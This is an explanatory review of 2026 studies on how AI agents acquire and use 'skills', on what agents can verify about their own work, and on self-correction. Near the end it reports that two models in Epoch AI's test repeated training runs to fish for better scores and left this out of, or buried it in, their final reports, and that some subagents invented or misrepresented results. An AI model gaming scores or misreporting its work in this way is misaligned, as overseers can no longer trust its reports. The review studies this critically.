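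The teacher's result doesn't fit the explanation either, since the teacher had the human-written skills and its hints should have helped. When Claude models wrote the skills, the average rose from 32.4% for one-shot skills to 34.3% with the teacher's help, but it fell from 28.4% to 20.7% when Gemini models wrote them. The solving agent opened only 60% of the skills written with a teacher's help, compared with 71% of the one-shot skills, so some of the hints may never have reached it.

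The teacher made a clearer difference over more rounds. Zhong and colleagues ran both feedback methods for four rounds on office tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the skills. Accuracy rose steadily with a teacher, but when the agent had only its own attempts to learn from, it improved after the first revision and then got much worse. This supports the explanation, but only for one skill-writing model and one group of tasks.

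The generated skills contained about 40% of the key points needed for the tasks, compared with 93% for the human-written skills. At least 98.9% of each method's skills contained only instructions, while about a third of the human-written ones included scripts. Where the gain comes mainly from code, as in FinSkillBench, skills generated by these methods would usually lack the most useful part.

### How Trace2Skill turns trajectories into skills

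Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, improve a skill by studying many attempts at once. Their main test used 400 spreadsheet tasks, half for building the skill and half for testing it. The procedure has three stages:

1. The agent attempts each of the 200 building tasks with a starting skill, and the benchmark marks each attempt as right or wrong.
2. Copies of the model study one trajectory each and propose a change to the skill. For a success, the copy notes what might work again. For a failure, it opens the files, compares the output with the correct answer and tests a possible fix. It proposes nothing if it can't explain the failure.
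3. The model merges up to 32 proposals at a time, then merges the results until one remains. It favours changes that recur and drops one-off ones. Ordinary code then applies the edits and rejects any that refer to missing files.

One run produced 323 proposals. The first round of merging reduced them to 11, and the second to one. The most common lesson, in 55% of the proposals, was to recalculate formulas after writing them and check the stored results. The model put rarer lessons, such as how to read cell colours, into separate reference files.

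The table shows success on the 200 unseen tasks. Each of two Qwen3.5 models revised the skills using its own trajectories:

| Skill | Larger model (122B) | Smaller model (35B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| Written from memory | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| The same, revised from trajectories | 40.2% | 24.5% |
| Anthropic's spreadsheet skill | 48.3% | 9.7% |
| The same, revised from trajectories | 69.8% | 29.7% |

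The larger model wrote the draft skill from memory for both models. The draft made almost no difference to their results, but revising it using trajectories raised scores by 14.0 points for the larger model and 4.3 for the smaller one. Revising the human-written skill gave the best results for both models, even though the smaller one did worse with the original version than with no skill.

Some lessons carried over to other kinds of tasks. The smaller model used spreadsheet trajectories and an answer key for those tasks to build a skill that raised the larger model's score on questions about Wikipedia tables from 23.7% to 81.4%. With Anthropic's skill, the larger model scored 74.7%.

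### What happens without the correct answers

Trace2Skill also has a simpler version in which the model reads only the log of each failed run. It still knows that the run failed, but it can't open the files, see the correct answer or test a fix. The table compares the two versions using failed runs only, with the larger model using the finished skills:

| Author and starting skill | Before | Log only | Log, files and answers |
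|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, Anthropic's skill | 48.3% | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| Larger model, draft from memory | 26.2% | 27.2% | 49.0% |
| Smaller model, Anthropic's skill | 48.3% | 37.8% | 65.0% |
| Smaller model, draft from memory | 26.2% | 22.0% | 27.2% |

This is the most direct test of whether new information explains the difference, and it mostly supports that view. The larger model barely improved its own draft when it knew only which runs had failed, but it gained 22.8 points when it had the files and answers. The first row is an exception, because the larger model started from a good human-written skill and could learn just as much from the logs. The comparison can't show how much the answers alone contributed, because the fuller version also had the files and could test its fixes.

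An audit of 33 failures that both versions had diagnosed suggests why the logs are misleading. The two versions strongly agreed on the cause or the remedy in only four cases and clearly disagreed in 18. When a log contained a parsing error message, the log-only version blamed that error in 57% of cases and the fuller version in 14%. Agents often recover from such errors, so the message may be unrelated to the final mistake. In one case, the log-only version invented three causes for a failure even though the output was already correct.

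Ni and colleagues did the audit themselves on a small sample. But an agent plausibly diagnoses its mistakes better when it can compare its output with the right answer, especially since agents often misjudge their own work.

### MUSE-Autoskill: learning from one success

An agent can also write down how it solved a task. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent using GPT-5.5 attempted 75 SkillsBench tasks without skills and turned each usable successful attempt into a skill. It then tried the same tasks five times. The agent averaged 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with its own skills and 59.7% with human-written ones.

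The abstract emphasises a different comparison. On the 47 tasks for which the agent managed to write a skill, it scored 85.2% with its own skills and 81.2% with the human-written ones. The published averages also reveal what happened on the other 28 tasks:

| | 47 tasks with a self-written skill | Other 28 tasks | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 74.9% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Self-written skills | 85.2% | No skill, counted as 0% | 53.4% |
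| Human-written skills | 81.2% | about 24% | 59.7% |

The middle column follows from the other two. For example, 47.0% of 75 tasks equals 35.2 full successes, and so does 74.9% of 47 tasks, which leaves no successes for the other 28. The agent therefore wrote skills only for tasks it could already do at least some of the time. Those skills made it more reliable, but human-written skills also let it solve tasks on which it had never scored.

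Codex shows the same pattern, earning no credit outside the 47 tasks for which it wrote skills. The agents would probably have missed some good attempts if they had judged their own success, so the verifier's marks probably guided the choice of tasks.

Retesting on the same task also favours the self-written skills. Lin and colleagues found no copied answers in them, but some contained file names or numerical ranges from the original attempt. On a heating-control task, the agent's own skill lowered its success from 80% to 20%, because the skill repeated a calibration that had suited one noisy simulation. The self-written skills did help a different agent, Hermes, which scored 59.0% on the 47 tasks without skills, 64.3% with human-written skills and 82.8% with those from MUSE-Autoskill.

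### Documentation, code and public datasets

Experts have already written down much of what a skill needs, but not in a form that agents can easily use. *SkillFoundry* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for scientific fields its skill library covers poorly, then searches for official documentation, code repositories and papers. It extracts a procedure's inputs, steps and software requirements from these sources and packages them as a skill. The system had built 286 skills from 394 sources when the paper appeared.

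With these skills, a coding agent's average score on MoSciBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, rose from 61.2% to 66.7%. The percentages are consistent with datasets of 13 to 17 questions each. If so, the agent answered about five more of 88 questions correctly, which makes the gain less certain than it looks.

Shen and colleagues also had the system write skills for two genomics jobs, one of which was to identify the types of 228,635 heart cells. With the skills, Codex's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 82.9%. Much of the improvement probably came from labelling more cells, since the share it labelled at all rose from 81.1% to 99.2%. SpatialAgent, a specialist system with expert-chosen tools and extra reference data, reached 87.1% accuracy.

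The other job used scDRS, a program that links genetic studies of a disease or trait to individual cells. The biomedical agent Biomni often left out a setting that filters the data, so the program scored noisy genes. With the skill, its average error against an expert's analysis fell from 0.11 to 0.02, and two of three runs matched the expert exactly. The developers of scDRS had already supplied the missing knowledge, so the agent only had to find and organise it.

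SkillFoundry's own tests mainly check that a skill runs and gives stable results. An incorrect method could pass both checks, so the expert comparison is much stronger evidence than the fact that every skill in the library passed.

*Prompt2Skill* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with only a user's description of the task. The system searches public sources for suitable datasets, or generates questions if it finds none, and uses them to test changes to a skill. Across four kinds of task and five models, scores were on average 10.8 points higher than with direct prompting. When the system finds a dataset, the dataset's creators have in effect provided the answers. Generated questions are riskier because the system keeps a question if the model's own answer matches the generated answer, and both answers may be wrong.

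### SkillForge: learning from experts' replies

A company's records can show how its experts solve problems. *SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds skills for customer support at Alibaba Cloud from 1,883 past tickets. A model first extracts common solutions, tools and product rules from tickets and documentation. An agent using the resulting skills agreed with the experts' actual replies 4.3 points more often than one using skills from a general-purpose skill writer that hadn't seen the tickets.

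The system then improves a skill in three rounds. It compares the agent's replies with the experts', groups the failures by cause and edits the relevant instructions. Agreement on later, unseen tickets rose as follows:

| Starting skill | Gain after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human experts | 4.1 points | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| Built from tickets | 2.4 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
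| Written without seeing tickets | 7.7 | 8.4 | 11.6 |

These gains are relative to the starting skill, not to an agent without a skill. A language model judged the answers by comparing them with one expert's reply, though it also accepted other correct solutions and agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on a sample.

Liu and colleagues conclude that automatic revision can surpass expert-written skills. Revision did improve the skills, but the improvement came from other expert work, the experts' replies to tickets. Those replies also limited the improvement. Errors in tone and tool use kept falling, but errors of knowledge stopped falling after the first round. Experts sometimes contradicted each other, and many left out the reasoning behind their answers, so the system couldn't learn it from the tickets.

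### SkillPlumber: revising until the test passes

Some of the largest gains reported in late 2026 come from SkillPlumber, which Tan and colleagues built to improve the self-written skills in their 207-task test. A run can fail because an instruction was wrong or because the agent ignored a good one, and the two need different corrections. SkillPlumber therefore has a model label every instruction as followed, not followed or not relevant to that run, without seeing whether the run passed.

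For example, suppose a skill includes an instruction to report a total in US dollars, but the agent sees that all the orders are in euros and skips the conversion. The instruction was correct but the agent didn't follow it, so the system rewrites it to require conversion even when all the orders use one currency. A fresh agent then tries the task with the revised skill.

| Agent | No skill | First self-written skill | SkillRevise | SkillPlumber |
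|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 124 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 128 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 | 105 | 134 |

The numbers are tasks solved out of 207. SkillRevise is an earlier method that starts from the same skills and can also make up to five revisions. SkillPlumber solved 18 to 29 more tasks than SkillRevise, which is good evidence that its way of diagnosing failures helps.

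The comparison with no skill is much less fair. SkillPlumber gets a pass/fail result from the benchmark's verifier after every attempt and stops at the first success. It has no access to the test code or the expected answers, but it gets up to six attempts, while the agent without a skill gets one. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt would pass at least once in six independent attempts 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶) without learning anything. Tan and colleagues also replay the finished skills, because a single pass can be luck. A fairer baseline would give the agent without a skill the same six attempts and feedback.

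The design suits a job that someone repeats exactly and can check automatically. It doesn't test whether the skill helps with a new task.

### Who supplied the correct answers?

| System | New information | Source of the answers or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trace2Skill | Marked attempts at 200 tasks | The benchmark's answer key |
| SkillLearnBench, teacher feedback | Hints after failed attempts | Human-written skills |
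| MUSE-Autoskill | One successful attempt per task | Probably the benchmark's verifier, plus the agent's own tests |
| SkillFoundry | Documentation, code and papers | Experts wrote the sources; the system tests whether skills run |
| Prompt2Skill | Public datasets or generated questions | The datasets' creators, or a model |
| SkillForge | Support tickets and documentation | Human experts' past replies |
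| SkillPlumber | A verdict after each attempt | The benchmarks' tests |

In most of these cases the agent wrote the skill but still drew on an expert's knowledge. The clearest gains without such help are the one-shot and self-feedback results in SkillLearnBench, but the agent still scored more than 40 points lower with those skills than with human-written ones.

Whether this saves experts time depends on which records already exist. Alibaba's support staff had answered their tickets as part of their normal work, and the scDRS developers had already documented their program. A laboratory with no such records would first have to prepare marked examples, and marking 200 could easily take an expert longer than writing the skill.

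## What can an agent not verify about its own work?

An agent can't verify that it has understood a task correctly if all its checks rely on the same understanding. It also can't verify facts that its workspace doesn't contain, such as whether an instrument was working properly. In one study, an agent ran a nine-stage investment process 33 times and never produced a portfolio that met the client's limits, although its later compliance and risk checks all passed. Agents can reliably check narrower things, such as whether a program passes a supplied set of tests.

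### Three kinds of check

| Kind of check | Examples | What the agent learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound within its scope | Supplied tests, a case with a known answer, a proof checker | Whether the work meets the conditions that the check covers |
| Shares the mistake | Tests that the agent writes from its own reading of the task, a second run of the same code | Whether the work agrees with the agent's own reading or method |
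| Needs outside facts | Instrument calibration, a client's intent | Nothing, until someone supplies the fact |

All three can come up in the Raman example. The agent can fit an artificial spectrum whose peak width it knows to check whether the fitting routine recovers that width. But suppose the user wants a peak's full width and the agent takes "width" to mean half of that. If the agent's test uses the same definition, the test passes and every reported width is half what it should be. Running the same code again won't reveal the error, because it will produce the same wrong widths.

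Suppose a colleague measured the silicon reference on a different day from the sample and wrote the wrong date on the file. Both files may look normal, so the agent would have to ask the colleague or request a new measurement to find the mistake.

### Why a check can pass when the reading is wrong

An agent that builds a check from its own reading of a requirement can only show that its work meets that reading. The work is certain to meet the real requirement only if the agent's reading covers every condition of the requirement.

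Suppose an agent reads the requirement correctly 70% of the time and always does the work exactly as it understood it. A check built from its own reading then passes every time. After a pass, the probability that the reading was right is

(0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 70%

which is the same as before the check. Adding more checks of this kind doesn't change it. A check built separately from the client's document might pass all the correct cases but only 20% of the misread ones. After a pass, the probability would be

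(0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 92%

In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) applies a similar standard to code, taken from Mayo and Spanos's work in the philosophy of science. A test is "severe" if it would very probably have failed had the claim been false. The check in the first calculation isn't severe, because it has no chance of failing when the reading is wrong.

### A nine-stage investment process

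FinSkillBench normally scores each investment task separately. Bek and colleagues linked nine of these tasks so that each one's output became the next one's input. GPT-4.1, given the benchmark's curated skills, had to turn a client's mandate (a set of investment limits) into a portfolio drawn from 30 US stocks.

The team ran the process 33 times with correct inputs from a reference program at every stage, and another 33 times with each stage working from the agent's own earlier outputs.

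| | Correct inputs | Agent's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Final portfolio met the client's limits | 33 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| Closeness to the best possible portfolio | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| Stage 1: read the mandate | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Stages 2–3: research companies, estimate returns | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage 4: build the portfolio | 0.751 | 0.000 |
| Stages 5–9: monitor limits, stress-test, identify risks, fix breaches, rebalance | 1.000 | 1.000 |

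Bek and colleagues traced the failure through the run logs:

1. The first stage turned the mandate into a list of settings that looked plausible but didn't follow the expected format.
2. The program that prepares the limits for the optimiser couldn't find several of them and left them out without an error message. They included the limits on single stocks and sectors. The program also lost the limits on beta (how strongly a portfolio moves with the market) and tracking error (how far its returns stray from a benchmark's).
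3. The agent built a portfolio without those limits.
4. The monitoring stage compared the portfolio with the same incomplete list and found no breach.
5. The final check used the original mandate, and the portfolio failed.

For example, suppose the mandate allows at most 8% in any one stock. The first stage records this as `single_stock_cap`, but the next program looks for `max_position`. It finds nothing and sets no limit, so the optimiser can put 10% in one stock. The monitoring stage has no single-stock limit to check, so it reports that the portfolio complies. The portfolio may also be very close to the best one, because moving two percentage points from one stock to others changes little.

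The scoring missed the fault too, because it compares each stage's answer with the right answer for the input that stage received. The monitoring stage received an incomplete list of limits, for which "no breach" was the right answer, so it scored 1.000. The first stage's score doesn't reveal the fault either, because it measures only the structure of the answer and is 0.500 in both modes.

The claim in the paper's abstract that every per-stage control reported success is too broad, because the building stage scored 0.000. Someone who could see that score would have known by stage 4 that something was wrong. An agent doing real work has no reference answer to compare with, so it would see only its own later checks, all of which passed.

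The study shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is, because it used one older model, one mandate and one set of stocks. None of the 33 runs succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate in that setup is 0 to about 11%.

The cause is also less certain than the step-by-step account suggests. The supplied optimiser couldn't express limits on beta or tracking error, so some portfolios might have failed even if the agent had read the mandate correctly. The runs with correct inputs don't settle this, because they corrected the input to every stage, not just the reading of the mandate. A more informative test would correct only the first stage's output and let the agent complete the later stages using its own results.

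### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Proof checkers are among the most reliable checks an agent can run, but a proof covers only what its specification states, and it may depend on unproved assumptions. Verus is a proof checker for programs written in the language Rust. The programmer specifies what a function must do, and Verus tries to prove that the code does it for every possible input. This invented function should return the larger of two numbers:

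```
fn larger(a: u32, b: u32) -> (m: u32)
    ensures m >= a, m >= b
{
    assume(a >= b);
    a
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. The code always returns the first number, which is wrong whenever the second is larger. Verus would still accept it, because the `assume` statement makes Verus treat a ≥ b as true without proof. The specification is also too weak, because a function that always returned 4,294,967,295, the largest number this type can hold, would meet it without any assumptions.

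Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, studied this problem with doubly linked lists, in which every item records the items before and after it. They counted assume statements and axioms, which Verus accepts without proof. Without a skill, they worked with Claude for hours and reduced the assume statements from 75 to 11. Verus then reported 45 successful verifications and no errors, even though the 11 assumptions remained.

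The team turned what it had learned into a skill. Its instructions include never weakening a specification to make a proof succeed, and justifying every condition by the original description of the list. Six runs with the skill gave very different results:

| List | Model | Assume statements | Axioms | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index-based | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 10 |
| Index-based | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 50 |
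| Index-based | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Index-based | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 20 |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| SlotMap | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 10 |

These runs don't show how much the skill helped, because the team didn't run the same models on the same task without it. The two runs without any assumptions both used Claude 4.8 Max and took the longest, so the model and the extra time may explain the result.

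One of those two proofs specifies exactly how each operation changes the order of the list, while the other mainly specifies which items the list contains and which come first and last, so it could miss an ordering mistake in the middle. In the Claude 4.6 run on the same list, Verus assumed without proof that the function linking one item to the next was correct, though that function is a central part of the program.

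An agent can find unproved assumptions fairly easily with a text search, but deciding whether the specification describes the list people want requires going back to the original request.

### A skill that tells the agent to refute its own code

If agents tend to confirm their own work, a skill could instruct them to look for faults instead. İşcan tested a skill based on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their theories. Its instructions are to treat a program as a conjecture, design the hardest tests possible, and revise the program before answering. İşcan publicly recorded the hypotheses and success thresholds before collecting the data.

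The study compared the full skill with no skill, with the skill's headings alone, and with general programming advice of the same length. Each program had to pass the tests for a short Python problem from HumanEval+, which has about 764 tests per problem.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Headings only | 95.7% | 56.7% |
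| Full skill | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| General advice | 96.9% | 54.3% |

The Sonnet result is weak evidence about the skill. İşcan had predicted a gain of at least five percentage points, but Sonnet failed only eight of 163 problems without help, so even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 4.9 points.

The small Qwen model had plenty of room to improve, and the full skill raised its score by 22 points. But the headings alone did the same, so the instructions for refuting the code added nothing measurable. The full skill could still have a modest advantage over general advice, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.3 to +9.2 points. The best-of-eight score counts a problem as solved if any of eight programs passes, but a user wouldn't know which one to keep.

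İşcan therefore had the small model rate its own eight programs using the skill's criteria. Its top choice passed 25.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a random choice. Always keeping the first program, which the model generated without random sampling, would have passed 37.2% of the time. The model is very small, and a stronger one might judge better.

The study tests whether instructions to refute code improve the result. It doesn't test the value of running severe tests, because the small model had no test results before it answered. An instruction to "find the worst case" doesn't supply that case or its correct answer.

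### Can a model correct itself without new information?

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reconsiders its answer without tools, feedback or new facts. Early results were discouraging, including two from 2023 that İşcan cites. Huang and colleagues found that reconsidering lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 75.9% to 74.7%. Valmeekam and colleagues found that a model checking its own plans accepted 84.5% of the invalid ones.

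Newer studies show that the result depends heavily on the task. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on questions about reading, school mathematics, and cause and effect. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings for reading, 10 of 28 for mathematics, and 9 of 26 for cause and effect.

Revision can correct wrong answers and spoil right ones. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, r the share of wrong answers repaired, and h the share of right answers spoiled, then

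change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Two Llama models show why this matters:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (a) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired (r) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled (h) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their errors. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so many right answers that its accuracy still fell. An agent that is right 90% of the time gains from revision only if the share of errors it corrects is more than nine times the share of right answers it makes wrong. The errors that stronger models still make may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a 2026 study of six leading models, cites a result by Li in which weaker models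 corrected a larger share of their own mistakes.

One remedy is to revise only the answers that are likely to improve. Zhang trained a program to pick these answers using signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on cause-and-effect questions, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision produced no improvement. Zhang describes the selective-revision results as exploratory. The program also had to learn from examples with known answers, so it relies on outside information.

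In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the clearest gains from self-correction where answers are easy to check. In their satisfiability puzzles, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" holds if A and C are true. Finding a solution to a long formula is hard, but checking one is simple. When models reviewed their own answers to these puzzles, they corrected about 66% of their errors on average across five models, and changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of all puzzles. On harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, that second figure rose to as much as 13.25%.

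The puzzle's full requirement is in the prompt, so the model can compare its answer with the formula. The nine-stage agent compared its portfolio with its own faulty summary. Self-correction should therefore help most when an agent can check its work against a complete, exact requirement, though neither study tested long tasks with tools. Without such a requirement, an agent reviewing its work can make needless changes. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

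### Open-ended research

In research, an agent also has to judge whether a question matters and whether the evidence answers it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results.

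They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had drawn broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets.

A separate subagent reviewed each of the agents' drafts, seeing only the finished PDF. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the experts' criticisms. For one paper, both the expert and the subagent objected that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. But the subagent's reviews listed such serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

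The agents' main failure was not acting on criticism that was already available. The study can't show how well the AI reviewer recognises good research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, usually recommending a "weak reject" when the experts thought a paper should clearly be rejected.

Narrower checks, which compared a claim with data the agent already had, worked well. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all five when it checked their work. In another case, an agent rechecked the statistics behind a surprising reversal and found an error.

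The evidence comes from only two research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Another run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had similar problems, so the particular model and harness are unlikely to be the only cause.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test with a measurable goal. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for training language models, then compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for training time, and Fable's gave no improvement.

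Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report.

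Here the models recognised the problem but did not report it properly. Anyone reading only the final reports would have believed that both methods worked, so Epoch's researchers had to examine the runs. Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable misreporting in the final papers. The two studies used different models and instructions, but having a score to maximise may also have made Epoch's agents more likely to exaggerate.

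Newer models still need checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Remedies, tested and untested

| Remedy | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Check the work against the original requirement | The final check in the nine-stage process caught all 33 failures | Whether the agent can then repair the portfolio |
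| Use a separate AI reviewer | It found serious faults in both research papers, but the agents didn't fix them | Whether it can distinguish good research from bad |
| Have experts review chosen handoffs | Experts have reviewed finished papers | Whether earlier review prevents failures, and at what cost |

Bek and colleagues recommend that compliance checks use the original mandate instead of the agent's version. This addresses the fault directly, but a real mandate is often an ordinary document, so someone has to turn it into limits that a program can check and may make a mistake in doing so. The check is still valuable because the two readings, if independent, are less likely to contain the same mistake. A simpler safeguard would be for the program to stop with an error whenever an expected limit is missing.

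A separate reviewer helps only if it has the information needed to check the work. A second model that received the agent's incomplete list of limits would probably approve the portfolio too. In the Trace2Skill audit, a model often misdiagnosed failures when it saw only the log and not the files or correct answers.

AI reviewers can also reward the wrong features. When İşcan used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade work produced with the refutation skill, it gave 10 of 20 points to a text that had the skill's headings but no code or procedure. Genuine answers written with the skill averaged 14. The grader gave very similar scores when it marked the same work again, so repeating the review wouldn't have exposed the problem.

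Kirgis and colleagues also tried a checkpoint during the work. For the first 48 hours, the agents couldn't start writing their papers unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The checkpoint didn't stop either agent from settling on a direction too early, one of them after five hours.

Bek and colleagues suggest supervising the investment process at two handoffs, one after the agent reads the mandate and one when it turns the limits into a portfolio. That would be much less work than reviewing all nine stages, but nobody has tested the approach. A useful trial would give experts the same time either to check the first handoff or to review the finished portfolio, then compare how many final portfolios meet the client's original limits.

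## How much expertise must the agent still bring?

An agent with a good skill must still be able to operate the tools and recognise when the procedure doesn't fit the case. On SkillsBench, the models that do better without skills usually do better with them too. In FinSkillBench, where tested code does the calculations, most of the models that could run the code got similar results. Many published skills lack instructions on when to stop or ask a person, so the agent or its user has to decide.

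### Three views of where the expertise should sit

Anthropic holds that skills turn "a capable generalist into a knowledgeable specialist". It compares today's agents to a maths genius who would work out your taxes from first principles, when most people would rather have a professional who has filed thousands of returns. On this view, skills add experience to the model's reasoning. Anthropic says experts can create and test a first skill in under 30 minutes, and it even lists a skill for choosing research problems.

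Adamidis and colleagues, who built the photoluminescence tools, want to put the expertise in fixed code instead. The model picks a tool and fills in its settings, and the laboratory can swap in a different model. They argue that a more capable model wouldn't solve their problem, because it could still choose a different analysis each time. They also cite tests by Vriza and colleagues in which models wrote code to run scientific instruments. On the hardest task, success ranged from 0% for GPT-4o-mini to 100% for OpenAI's o3, which shows how much the choice of model matters when the model writes the code. Adamidis and colleagues didn't compare different models operating their tools, so the choice could still matter when the code is fixed.

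An older line of thought casts doubt on both views. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into a curve, and physics gives the radius r of the curve that restores balance:

1/r = g tan θ / v²

where θ is the angle of lean, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the curve need be only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

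Similarly, in a 1974 study of groups trying to build a new type of gas laser, the sociologist Harry Collins found none that had succeeded from published articles alone. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separates three kinds of knowledge: knowledge that people could state but haven't, knowledge in the body (such as balance on a bicycle), and knowledge that people gain only by living in a community (such as how to cycle in its traffic). An author can write the first kind into a skill once somebody asks the right question, but the other two are much harder to write down.

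Edward Feigenbaum helped build early expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. By 1977, he had concluded that the programs' power came mainly from specialist knowledge rather than general reasoning, which supports Anthropic's view. But he had also found that getting that knowledge out of the experts was the bottleneck, which makes 30 minutes look optimistic for anything difficult.

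### The same skills with weaker and stronger models

Li and colleagues conclude from SkillsBench that smaller models with skills can match larger models without them. In the first release, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 with skills beat Claude Opus 4.5 without them.

| Model | Release | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | First | 11.0% | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | First | 22.0% | 45.3% |
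| Claude Opus 4.6 | First | 30.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Current | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Current | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | Current | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | Current | 51.5% | 67.3% |

Haiku with skills beats Opus 4.5 without them, but that result depends on the choice of rival, because Opus 4.6 without skills beats Haiku with them. The comparison also gives skills to only one of the models. When both have skills, Opus 4.5 leads Haiku by 17.6 points, up from 11.0 when neither does. MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1 show the same pattern in the current version. The smaller model with skills just passes the larger one without them, but the larger model's lead is wider when both have skills than when neither does.

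The 18 model-harness pairs in Li and colleagues' current results allow a broader check. The correlation between a pair's score without skills and its score with them is 0.84. A pair that scores one point higher without skills also scores about one point higher with them, on average. If skills replaced most of what the stronger models bring, the scores with skills would lie much closer together. (Part of the correlation is automatic, because a task on which the skill makes no difference adds the same amount to both scores.)

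Other studies disagree about which models gain most. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, finds several reports of larger relative gains for weaker models but treats the pattern as a hypothesis, since the studies used different harnesses and definitions of gain. In one of them, skills made a model more likely to succeed at least once in four attempts but lowered its average success rate, perhaps by encouraging it to explore. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* found that Nvidia's Nemotron models barely benefited. Kimi K2.6 gained only 7.1 points there, compared with 20.6 on SkillsBench, so a model's ability to use skills also varies between evaluations.

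### Weaker models with tested code

Bek and colleagues' investment tasks are a better test of the fixed-tool view, because nine models had access to the same scripts. These are the original scores:

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.330 | 0.735 | 0.405 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.380 | 0.678 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.458 | 0.658 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.191 |
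| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.534 | 0.659 | 0.125 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.430 | 0.520 | 0.091 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.274 | 0.285 | 0.011 |
| Grok-4 | 0.104 | 0.077 | −0.027 |
| Phi-4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Of the first six models, GPT-4.1 scored lowest without skills and highest with them. The fixed-tool view predicts this, because being unable to optimise a portfolio in text matters little once a script does it.

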